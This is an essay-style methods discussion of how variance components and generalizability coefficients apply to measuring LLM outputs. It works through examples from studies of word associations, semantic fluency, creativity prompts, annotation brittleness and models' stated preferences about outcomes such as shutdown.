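A researcher who used only one wording would not see this problem. The analysis could not separate the item variance from the item-by-wording variance, so it would put the item variance at 0.070 instead of 0.060. After 100 runs, the coefficient would appear to be 0.070 / (0.070 + 0.001), or 0.99. That figure applies only to the wording tested, and the correct coefficient for a claim about any fair wording is 0.85.

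### Fixed and random facets

A facet is *random* if its conditions in the study stand in for a larger set that the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. Human raters are often a random facet. *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, for example, treats its raters as a sample from an infinite pool of interchangeable raters. A facet is *fixed* if the conclusion covers only the conditions in the study.

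In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Solomon Messing treats wordings as random factors and models and temperatures as fixed ones. Researchers usually choose a model on purpose, and Messing compares temperature to a dose that they set rather than sample. Salience studies can follow the same division. Formats could be treated as fixed or random, since a researcher might care about three particular layouts or about any layout a program could read.

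The choice changes the coefficient. Suppose a second study of the 20 problems adds two more formats and finds that 0.012 of the original item variance of 0.060 was really item-by-format variance, which a study with one format could not detect. The remaining item variance is 0.048. The new study has ten wordings, three formats and five runs of each combination. If formats are random, the item-by-format variance divided by three counts as error:

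0.048 / (0.048 + 0.010/10 + 0.012/3 + 0.100/150) = 0.89

If formats are fixed, the same 0.004 moves into the part that the study is trying to measure:

(0.048 + 0.004) / (0.048 + 0.004 + 0.010/10 + 0.100/150) = 0.97

Both figures come from the same answers, but the higher one supports a narrower claim, that the order of the problems would hold under new wordings when scores are averaged over these three formats. *Beyond classical metrics*, a paper on brain and body measurements, likewise treats reliability as relative to the conditions a researcher wants to generalize to. A coefficient means little unless the paper reporting it names those conditions.

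### Telling models apart

So far, items have been the object of measurement. To compare models, a researcher gives them all the same prompts and estimates two more components. The model-by-item component (MI) captures lasting differences, such as one model naming poverty more readily than the others under every wording. The model-by-item-by-wording component (MIW) captures differences that come and go with the wording. The relative coefficient for what distinguishes one model's profile from another's is:

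MI / (MI + MIW/w + E/(w × r))

The item component is left out because it describes what all the models have in common. Leaving it out can change the coefficient a lot. In the earlier "sea" example, with two models and two wordings, the item component is 0.138 and the three-way component is 0.012, so a single wording would rank water, beach and salt with a coefficient of about 0.92. But the model-by-item estimate is below zero, so the coefficient for differences between the models is 0.

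### Fifteen outcomes and five ways of asking

Jason Hung used this kind of analysis on real models in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, a study from a research sprint in August 2026. It measures preferences between outcomes that the prompt supplies, not salience. The 15 outcomes concern the model itself, such as shutdown, repetitive work and human oversight. Hung put them to eight models through five *instruments*, which are different ways of eliciting a preference:

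- The model chooses between two outcomes.
- The model predicts which of two outcomes it would choose.
- The model collects points until a stated cost becomes too high, with the size of the cost given in numbers.
- The model does the same with the size of the cost described in words.
- The model states how much of one outcome it would trade for another.

Hung repeated each measurement five times, for a total of 11,400 scored answers. The analysis of variance needed a score for every combination, but some were missing, so Hung dropped Claude Opus 4.8, Hermes 3 and Llama 3.1 70B and analysed the other five models. Claude refused in 18.4% of its answers and gave an exchange rate of exactly zero for every scored outcome, while Hermes reached the length limit in about a third of its responses. A mixed model, which Messing uses, can handle uneven data, but it would not have solved the problem that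 the missing answers came mostly from particular models.

| Source | Variance component | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
| Model by outcome | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
| Instrument by outcome | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
| Model by instrument by outcome | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
| Residual | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

Two of these components distinguish one model's profile from another's. The model-by-outcome component would persist if the instrument changed, but the three-way component is specific to the instrument, and it makes up 87.6% of their sum (0.1963 out of 0.2242). Chance alone can produce a share above zero, so Hung simulated 200 datasets in which the instruments had no effect. The share averaged 27.8% in these datasets and never exceeded 44.2%.

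Gemini's exchange rates could have inflated the real figure. Gemini stayed in the analysis even though 96% of these rates were zero. Hung rescaled each model's scores on each instrument to a common spread, which would have magnified the few rates that were not zero. But the share stayed between 81% and 93% whichever instrument was left out, so the exchange rates can't explain most of the share.

The components give a generalizability coefficient of 0.348 for five instruments and five repeats:

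0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.348

A coefficient of 0.348 means that the error variance is 1.87 times the signal variance (1/0.348 − 1). Both error terms are inversely proportional to the number of instruments, so with one instrument instead of five, the error variance would be five times as large, or 9.37 times the signal variance. For a coefficient of 0.80, the error variance can be only a quarter of the signal variance. That would take 9.37 / 0.25 = 37.5 instruments, or 38 in practice, with five repeats of each.

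Doubling the repeats from five to ten would raise the coefficient only to 0.378, while doubling the instruments would raise it to 0.516. Even with unlimited repeats, the coefficient would reach only about 0.415, or 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5), because repeats reduce only the residual term.

These numbers don't apply to paraphrases. Choosing between two outcomes and naming an exchange rate are different tasks, so switching instruments is a much larger change than replacing "name" with "list". Hung had planned to vary the wording as well but ran only one version of each instrument, so the study contains no estimate of how much a paraphrase would matter and no evidence that a salience study needs 38 wordings.

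The projection also assumes that new instruments would differ as much as the original five do. Across the 15 outcomes, choosing and predicting a choice correlated at 0.99, and the two versions of the points task correlated at 0.86, but choosing correlated at −0.29 with the points task that described costs in words. Adding more instruments that resemble the choice task would raise agreement among the instruments without showing whether the results hold for other kinds of instrument. A salience study could make the same mistake by adding wordings that barely differ.

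Hung describes 0.348 as a measure of how well a model's ranking of the outcomes generalizes. But the formula leaves out the preferences that the five models share, which are part of each model's ranking too. To ask which outcomes a given model favours, the outcome component has to join the signal, and the instrument-by-outcome component has to join the error:

(0.1883 + 0.0279) / (0.1883 + 0.0279 + (0.3124 + 0.1963)/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.65

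By this calculation, about 11 instruments would be enough to reach 0.80. The five instruments are too few for a dependable ranking, but they measure a model's own order of preference much better than they measure its differences from other models.

Averages over 15 outcomes also hide large differences between outcomes. When Hung analysed each outcome separately, the coefficient for telling the models apart was 0.89 for human oversight and 0.31 for shutdown. It was 0 for four outcomes, including the deletion of a model's weights and the ability to leave a distressing conversation. Each coefficient is based on only five models, so it could be as imprecise as the one in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. A salience study could similarly calculate a coefficient for each item, which could show that models differ reliably in how readily they name poverty but not in how readily they name war.

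### When the coefficient changes but the noise does not

A low coefficient doesn't necessarily mean that a model's answers are erratic. Żatuchin's *The Dice Roll Method* reports a very high coefficient and a very low one, both calculated from the logarithm of the number of brands in each answer. In the first dataset, which covers 250 brand questions, the object of measurement is a combination of model and question. In the second, Gemini answered five versions of a question about Valentine's gifts ten times each, with each version naming a different recipient, such as a husband or a girlfriend. Here the object of measurement is the version.

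| Data | Variance between objects | Residual variance | Coefficient at five runs (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 questions, three models | 0.414 | 0.080 | 0.96 (0.96 to 0.97) |
| Five versions of one question, Gemini | 0.006 | 0.082 | 0.27 (0.00 to 0.52) |

The residual variances are almost the same, but this may be partly luck because the two datasets used different rules for counting brands. The coefficients differ because the number of brands varies widely across the 250 questions but little across the five gift questions. Five runs are plenty to tell a question that brings up many brands from one that brings up few, but they can't reliably show whether Gemini names more brands for a husband than for a girlfriend.

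If the five versions had been paraphrases, similar results across them would have suggested that the measure was stable under rewording. The coefficient would still have been low, because the formula would have treated differences between paraphrases as signal. To test stability under rewording, those differences must be counted as error.

Both coefficients use the number of brands in an answer, not which brands the models named. An answer with Nike and Adidas would count as identical to one with Puma and Asics. The 0.96 therefore doesn't measure how reliable inclusion frequencies are.

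The first version of the paper gave coefficients of 0.58 at five runs, 0.74 at ten and 0.81 at 15, and recommended fixed numbers of runs for different kinds of study. Żatuchin has since withdrawn these results. The analysis program had replaced the real data with the output of a synthetic data generator. The corrected version instead advises a pilot of about ten runs, followed by this calculation for a coefficient of 0.80:

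runs = 4 × residual variance / variance between objects

For the 250 questions, the estimated number of runs needed is less than one, so a single run is enough. For the gift questions it is 56, but the interval starts at 19 and has no upper limit, because five versions are too few to show whether they differ at all. Żatuchin is chief executive of Rankfor.AI, which uses the method in a commercial product.

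The best evidence in the paper comes from other teams' data. Żatuchin registered the analysis plan in advance, then used the first ten runs in three public datasets to predict the reliability of averages over various numbers of runs. The prediction was within 0.05 in 37 of 39 cases. In one dataset, ChatGPT answered 62 political questions 100 times under each of five personas, and the first ten rounds predicted the reliability of 50-round averages to within 0.04. Projecting to more runs therefore seems to work, but these tests did not cover projecting to more wordings, which depends on whether the next wordings resemble the first ones.

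### Prompts, models and runs in a creativity task

Haase and colleagues tested all 12 models with all ten prompts in their plastic-bottle task, so they could separate the effects of models, prompts and runs on both the originality and the number of ideas.

| Source | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model by prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
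| Runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The 10.8% is the remainder after subtracting the other three shares. Prompts explain over a third of the variance in one score and very little in the other, even though both scores come from the same answers. A researcher therefore can't assume that a prompt set with little effect on list length will also have little effect on content.

Five of the ten prompts tried to change the answers, for example by telling the model to avoid generic ideas or to act as the most creative person on the planet. So the 36.4% mostly reflects deliberate steering, and paraphrases alone would probably explain much less. These strategies also affect the interaction between models and prompts. Grok 4.1 ranked first for originality with the creative persona but fell as low as 11th with other prompts, while Gemini 3 Pro ranked first or second with every prompt.

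Haase and colleagues told the models to use no titles or colons, and the models followed the instruction almost perfectly. It also had an unintended effect: the answers converged on the same phrasings, with more than 100 exact duplicates of common ideas, and the share of unique ideas fell by 5.9 percentage points compared with the baseline prompt. In a salience study, a change like this could raise an item's count simply because the model varied its wording less.

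The shares also show what different uses of ten runs per model would achieve, with models as the object of measurement:

| Design | Originality, relative | Originality, absolute | Number of ideas, relative | Number of ideas, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, ten runs | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Ten prompts, one run each | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Spreading the runs over ten prompts helps in every column. Giving different models different prompts lowers the figure from 0.76 to 0.45. When all models share a prompt that raises originality, it raises all their scores, so its effect largely cancels out. But if one model gets the creative persona and another gets the baseline, the full effect of the prompt counts as error.

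Haase and colleagues put the share due to prompts at 36.4%, with a 95% interval of 35.8% to 37.1%. They resampled the runs within each combination of model and prompt, so the interval applies only to the ten prompts they used. Under the usual assumptions, the true variance across prompts could plausibly be anywhere from half to about three times an estimate based on ten randomly chosen prompts, so 36.4% is only a rough estimate for prompts in general.

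### Spending a fixed number of runs

Messing tested ways to divide a fixed number of model calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Asking every question three times under one prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a division guided by the variance components. Asking as many questions as possible once each worked well until the questions ran out. After that, the guided division allocated calls to new wordings and had about half the error.

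The questions in a benchmark like MMLU are a sample, so asking more of them makes the average score more precise. Adding cues does the same for an association study if its claim is about an average over cues. But if the claim is about particular answers, such as how readily a model gives "war" as an answer, researchers can improve precision only by adding wordings, formats and runs.

With the total number of runs fixed, the residual error E/(w × r) stays the same however the researcher divides them, while IW/w falls with every new wording. If wordings cost nothing, the best plan would be to use each one once. There are two reasons not to go that far. At least two runs per wording are necessary to separate the effect of wording from chance, and each wording takes time to write and to check with independent judges. If a checked wording costs as much as c runs, the cheapest way to reach a given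 precision is to run each wording about this many times:

runs per wording = √(c × E / IW)

In the example with 20 world problems, E is ten times IW. Żatuchin estimates an average price of half a cent per call. If a checked wording costs five dollars, c is 1,000 and the formula gives 100 runs per wording; if it costs five cents, c is 10 and the formula gives 10 runs.

A study might have 6,000 runs to compare how readily four models name each of the 20 problems. The researcher keeps list length and temperature constant, chooses three formats as a fixed facet, and asks judges to approve the wordings. A pilot with ten wordings, three formats and five runs of each combination uses 150 runs per model, or 600 in total. This leaves 1,350 runs per model, or 450 in each format.

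Suppose the pilot repeats the components from the three-format example above, with two additions. The model-by-item component is 0.002, and 0.008 of the item-by-wording variance of 0.010 is specific to particular models. The remaining runs could then achieve the following:

| Wordings | Runs per wording in each format | Coefficient for item order within a model | Coefficient for differences between models |
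|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 90 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| 15 | 30 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| 45 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

Five wordings would be enough to rank the problems within each model, so the researcher could skip most of the runs. Comparing the models at a coefficient of 0.80 would take about 19 wordings. A real pilot could give a very different answer, so it is worth running one. Messing found that one or two sources usually accounted for most of the variance, but which ones depended on the task.

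If language models sort the answers into items, the pilot should also include several of these judges. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, differences between the three judge models contributed 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and cases on which they disagreed added 16.7%. Prompt wording alone contributed less than 0.5%, though its interaction with the judge added 12.4%. More runs or wordings with a single judge would not have reduced the largest source of error.

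In the main study, every model should get the same wordings, so that effects common to all models cancel out. The order of the calls matters too. Hung completed one repeat of every combination before starting the next, so running out of money would have meant fewer repeats rather than missing combinations. With this order, a change in a hosted model halfway through the study also affects all wordings about equally.

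The researcher can check the projection by splitting the wordings into two random sets and correlating the resulting profiles. The correlation should be close to the coefficient projected for the number of wordings in each set. For differences between models, the researcher first subtracts each item's average across the four models, because the problems that all models name readily would otherwise dominate the correlation. A correlation well below the projection suggests that the new wordings vary more than those in the pilot, perhaps because some of them change the meaning of the question.

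## What stability shows and what it does not

Variance components measure how much scores change with the wording, but they don't explain why. Suppose war appears in a model's answers in 70% of runs when the prompt is about the world's most "urgent" problems, and in 40% when it is about the most "important" ones. The model may have no stable salience to measure, or it may have a stable profile that any single wording samples poorly. Salience may also depend on context, in which case the wording is part of what the researcher has measured.

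### Three explanations for a score that moves

The argument against stable salience is that a model has no stored ranking of world problems and computes each token from the text so far. Because it learned from a huge number of writers, a slightly different question may lead to a very different kind of answer. Even if the order of problems stays the same when the question is reworded, that order might come from the question, since "climate" is a likely word in almost any English text about world problems.

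In Hung's preference study, most of the differences between models changed with the method of asking. The items that most models name first seem more stable. In Parikh's census, "oak" was the usual answer for trees with or without a one-word limit, which would be unlikely if nothing carried over between prompts. So the method of asking may explain small differences between models without explaining the leading items.

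The argument for a stable profile resembles the reasoning behind school tests. A pupil who solves one fraction problem and fails another still has some level of skill, which teachers estimate from many problems. Similarly, each wording may raise some scores and lower others for uninteresting reasons, such as the kind of web page on which a phrase is common. Averaging over many wordings would then largely cancel these effects. This argument works only if the wordings are interchangeable.

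Every prompt supplies some context, so no neutral question can reveal salience without it. When Parikh asked for "a precious stone" instead of "a gemstone", the models named diamond far more often. Jewellers traditionally call only a few gems precious, including diamond, so the models may have given good answers to two different questions. But a researcher can explain away any shift like this afterwards, so they should first predict which items a change will raise, then test the prediction on new wordings.

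Averaging the scores over many wordings can help separate the explanations. So can crossing meaning with sentence form, for example by putting several words for urgency and several for importance into the same set of sentences.

| Test | No stable salience | Stable profile, badly sampled | Salience depends on context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlate the average profiles from two random halves of the wordings | stays near zero | rises as wordings are added | rises as wordings are added |
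| Compare wordings about urgency with wordings about importance | no consistent difference | the difference shrinks as wordings are added | war stays higher for urgency |
| Change the mix of wordings | no settled average | the average hardly moves | the average moves with the mix |

Averaging alone can't show whether a profile was badly sampled or depends on context, because the two halves converge in both cases. Suppose war scores 0.70 when the wording asks about urgency and 0.40 when it asks about importance. An equal mix of wordings gives 0.55, and a mix with three-quarters about urgency gives 0.625. Both averages could be highly reliable, but reporting either as the model's salience for war would mostly reflect the choice of mix.

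Item-by-wording variance can come partly from differences in meaning between the wordings and partly from changes that don't affect meaning. Averaging over more wordings is a good way to reduce the second kind, but the first belongs in the results, with separate scores for urgency and importance.

### How stable people's associations are

Human data give some idea of how much stability to expect, but stability in a group's pooled responses does not imply stability in each member's responses. In *A Comparison of Word Association Measures as Predictors of Recall*, Mackenzie (1969) gave university students the same word association test twice, with one written response per cue. Mackenzie pooled the responses to each cue and correlated the resulting distributions between the two sittings and between parts of the sample. Both kinds of reliability averaged over 0.90.

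A group can be this stable even if its members are not. Suppose that at both sittings, 60% of students answer "table" with "chair", 20% with "wood", 10% with "leg" and 10% with "food". The group's reliability would look excellent whether every student repeated their own answer or each drew a word at random from those percentages each time. In the second case, only 42% would give the same answer twice (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1²).

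According to Mackenzie, researchers usually assumed that the share of a group giving a word equals the probability that any one member will give it. They needed this assumption because collecting a whole distribution of associations from one person is practically impossible. Mackenzie's results count against the assumption, because most of the variation on a single test came from differences between people, and many people responded consistently on the retest.

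Researchers can collect such a distribution from one language model by starting each run in a fresh context. The reliability of the model's scores is therefore closer to an individual's stability than to Mackenzie's figure of 0.90, which describes a group.

Studies of individuals usually measure the kind of answer people give. Fitzpatrick, Playfoot and colleagues (2015), in *Establishing the Reliability of Word Association Data*, gave 100 cues to twins aged 16 or over 65, and 36 of the younger ones took the test twice. They measured how closely each person's answers matched those of their age group, and how each answer was related to its cue. People were consistent on both measures. But someone who gave common answers both times could have given different ones the second time, so the results don't show how often people repeat the same words.

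Measured stability also depends on the choice of cues. Fitzpatrick and colleagues left out the thousand most frequent English words because such cues tend to produce predictable answers, which would have hidden differences between people. A study of models that used only cues such as "bread" could find high agreement between runs, wordings and models because "butter" is so dominant. Fitzpatrick and colleagues also found systematic differences between the two age groups. They advise comparing people only with norms from a matching population, so "human associations" is too vague a standard for judging a model.

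Published reliability figures for category lists often describe how many words people produce. In *Application of the Semantic Fluency Test*, 29 healthy older adults repeated one-minute fluency tests after two to four weeks. Their two scores correlated at 0.80 for birds and between 0.50 and 0.56 for animals, fruits, vegetables, means of transport and musical instruments. A person who named 12 birds each time would get the same score even if the two lists had no birds in common. However, when people list members of a category twice, their two lists tend to resemble each other more than they resemble other people's.

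### Wording effects on people and models

A shift in a model's answers when the instructions change is less surprising if people's answers shift too. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) tested whether they do, using annotation tasks in which people and models choose a label for a text. The prompt supplies the labels, so the study measures judgement under different instructions, not salience.

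Li and colleagues gave five open models four tasks: rating offensiveness, rating politeness, detecting irony and classifying emotions. They made some changes to a basic prompt that they expected not to affect people's answers, such as typing errors or a different order of labels, and others that they expected would, such as new labels or added definitions. Each model labelled every text 100 times per prompt. For every model and task, the changes expected to affect people's answers shifted the model's answers more, on average, than the other changes did. This supports the view that some sensitivity to wording is a reasonable response to a changed question.

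For the human part, they used ten prompts for offensiveness and ten for emotions, with ten US annotators for every pairing of prompt and text. No annotator saw more than one version of a task. The researchers then measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the answers to the basic prompt and to each variant. Here are some of the results for offensiveness:

| Change to the prompt | Five models | People |
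|---|---|---|
| Different conjunction | 0.03 to 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Request to be careful | 0.04 to 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Typing errors in labels | 0.09 to 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Labels in reverse order | 0.18 to 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Different number of labels | 0.35 to 0.57 | 0.35 |

Across both tasks, the average score was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. This does not necessarily mean that people were more sensitive to wording, because their scores were based on ten answers per text and the models' scores on 100. The divergence expected from chance is roughly inversely proportional to the sample size, so it would be about ten times as large for ten answers as for 100 from the same distribution. Even a changed conjunction gave people a score of 0.31, so much of their average is probably sampling error, as Li and colleagues also suspect.

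The researchers put more weight on the spread of the scores, which had a standard deviation of 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models. This suggests that people's answers depended less on the particular change. But the researchers had chosen six of the nine variants in each task because they had the largest, middling or smallest effects on the models. Choosing extremes would make the models' scores look more spread out than people's even if both were equally sensitive on average.

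The noise may also hide real effects on people. If the software returned the square root of the divergence, a chance level of 0.30 and a real shift of 0.18 would together give only about 0.35. A fairer comparison would draw ten of the 100 model answers for each text and include a second group of people who saw the basic prompt.

Wording affected people in at least some cases. Changes were statistically significant for five of the nine variants in the offensiveness task, including the reversed labels, and for three of nine in the emotion task, including typing errors in the labels. These results need some caution because the tests treated the texts as independent, although each annotator labelled 20 of them. One unusually strict group could have shifted the ratings of many texts, and this would have appeared in the tests as an effect of the wording.

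### Whether repeated runs resemble one person or a population

A table of counts from a hundred runs of a model looks like one from a hundred people. Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, tested this resemblance with a phonemic fluency task, in which people have one minute to say as many words beginning with F as they can. They compared 106 people with 34 models, some of which they ran with several reasoning settings, for a total of 45 configurations.

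Each configuration produced 106 lists. Every prompt described one of the human participants by age, education and number of correct words, and told the model to answer as that person. The prompts therefore varied between runs, which may have added some variety to the lists. Qiu and colleagues excluded 24 configurations from this comparison because their lists were too long on average or differed too much in length from some participants' lists, leaving 21 that all had close to the human total of 1,790 words. The last column below shows the average inclusion frequency of the words each source produced, calculated as the word total divided by the number of different words and the number of lists.

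| Source | Different words | Words found in only one list | Average inclusion frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 476 | 201 | 4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 226 | 73 | 7% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 158 | 40 | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73 | 20 | 23% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 62 | 8 | 27% |

Even the most varied model used fewer than half as many different words as people did. The most common human answer, "fun", came from only 34 of the 106 participants. Newer models were not reliably more varied. For example, Claude 4 Sonnet used 74 different words, compared with 226 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

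Mixing models didn't reproduce the variety of a human population either. Qiu and colleagues built 1,000 artificial groups by choosing a random model's list for each participant. These groups averaged 179 different words and never exceeded 214, so all of them were less varied than Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone. In each pair of models, on average, 74% of the smaller vocabulary also appeared in the larger one. The researchers suggest that training on similar internet text is a likely reason. If so, agreement between several models on what is salient is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

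These results show that the runs don't resemble a population, but they don't establish that the runs resemble one person. Testing that would require many F lists from the same person, who would remember the earlier ones. The safest description of 100 runs is 100 draws from one model under one set of conditions.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also matched people on one measure but not on another. The correlation between how common a word is in English and how often it appeared in the lists was 0.54 for Claude and 0.55 for people. But when Qiu and colleagues measured which words tended to appear in the same lists, the human and Claude patterns correlated at only 0.22. They take this as a sign that Claude organizes or retrieves words differently. With only 106 lists from each source, however, the patterns are noisy, and they don't report how well two halves of the human data agree. If the halves agree poorly,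 noise would explain part of the low correlation between Claude and people.

### Stable scores that mislead

A score can stay the same across every seed and paraphrase and still be misleading about what a model brings up in other tasks. Suppose a developer has trained a model to answer any question about world problems with a stock sentence about climate change. Climate would have an inclusion frequency of 1 under every wording. The score would correctly describe the answers to such questions, but it would be poor evidence that climate comes up readily elsewhere, for example when the model writes a story set in 2050. Testing whether it does requires a different task. The summary study made a similar check when it compared what models included with what they rated as important.

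An example in the prompt can have the same effect. In their free-association study, Schiekiera and colleagues showed every model the example cue "dog" with the answers "bark, leash, pet, animal, cat" in all 126 runs for every cue. If this example made "leash" a more common answer to "puppy", the increase would appear in both halves of the runs and could appear in all eight models. High split-half reliability and agreement between models therefore would not rule out the example's influence.

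Some adjustments can remove a stock answer without new data. Schiekiera and colleagues used *positive pointwise mutual information*, which compares a word's share of the answers to one cue with its share of all answers:

weight = log(share of answers to this cue / share of all answers), or 0 if the result is negative

If "life" makes up 5% of the answers to every cue, the ratio is 1 and its weight is 0 for each. If "leash" makes up 10% of the answers to "puppy" but 0.01% of all answers, it keeps a large weight. The adjustment therefore corrects for a word that a model gives in answer to every cue, but not for an example that affects only related cues.

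### Forced choice and free association

Schiekiera and colleagues studied how much of a model's internal organization researchers can recover from its answers alone. They tested eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 5,000 nouns as cues. In the free-association task, each model gave five words per run over 126 runs, for up to 630 answers per cue. In the forced-choice task, they shuffled the other 4,999 nouns into 313 groups of up to 16, and the model picked two from each group, for up to 626 choices per cue. The study used more than 17.5 million trials.

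The researchers then calculated the similarity of every pair of cues from the overlap between their weighted answers. For the internal measure, they calculated the similarity of the nouns' *hidden states*, the numbers that represent each noun inside the model. Finally, they correlated the two sets of similarities over 500,000 pairs of nouns. The results below are averages over models, layers and four ways of presenting the nouns.

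| Source of the similarities | Correlation with hidden states |
|---|---|
| Hidden states of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 |
| FastText, word vectors learned from web text | 0.20 |
| Free association | 0.18 |
| BERT, an older language model | 0.11 |

A model's own free associations matched its hidden states no better than FastText did, even though FastText has no connection to the model.

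Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the gap between the two tasks to sparse free-association data. The average cue produced only about 22 different words, out of many thousands that each model used across all cues. Unrelated cues may therefore share no answers, so "violin" and "tax" could get the same similarity of zero as "violin" and "harvest", even if the model represents one pair as closer than the other. Forced choice avoids this because every cue draws on nearly the same 5,000 nouns. If the model picked at random, two cues would still share about 78 choices (626² / 4,999), so differences in overlap can distinguish even distantly related pairs.

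Two other results fit this explanation. Compressing the free-association data, which lets cues with related but different answers count as similar, improved the match with hidden states. Free association was also nearly as good as forced choice at finding close neighbours, recovering on average 18% of the five nouns nearest to a cue in the hidden states, compared with 20% for forced choice. The difference grew for larger neighbourhoods, where free association provides less information.

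The tasks also call for different kinds of words. The forced-choice prompt specified similar or closely related words, whereas a good association need not be similar, as with "leash" for "dog". This difference may partly explain why forced choice matches hidden-state similarity better, but the study doesn't separate its effect from that of sparse data.

The correlation of 0.18 compares associations with hidden states, not with a second set of associations, so it is not a reliability coefficient. Spearman's correction for unreliable measurements implies that a correlation can't be higher than the square root of either measure's reliability. The correlation therefore shows only that the reliability of the free-association similarities is at least 0.03 (0.18²), and it could easily be 0.95. The forced-choice result similarly implies only a reliability of at least 0.18. Schiekiera and colleagues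 conclude that free association seems too noisy to add much, but "noisy" here means that it predicts hidden states poorly, not that it varies a lot between runs.

Anyone could calculate the missing reliability from the public data. Splitting the 126 runs into two sets of 63 and correlating their similarities would show how much the similarities change with the seed. Forced choice needs new data, because each candidate appeared with each cue only once. Repeating the same groups would produce nearly identical answers, since the first attempt at each answer used no random sampling. Shuffling the candidates into new groups would be a better test, because the model might choose "wolf" for "dog" from a group with "banana" and "violin" but not from one with "puppy" and "cat". The researchers acknowledge that the results depend on how they built the groups.

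They also trained a classifier to identify which of the eight models had produced a cue's pattern of similarities. It was correct 99.96% of the time for forced choice and 58.7% for free association, compared with 12.5% by guessing. The models' associations therefore differ in some consistent ways, even on cues the classifier had not seen. But each task used only one instruction and one example, so the differences may be specific to how the models respond to that prompt. Testing this would require collecting the associations again with other wordings.
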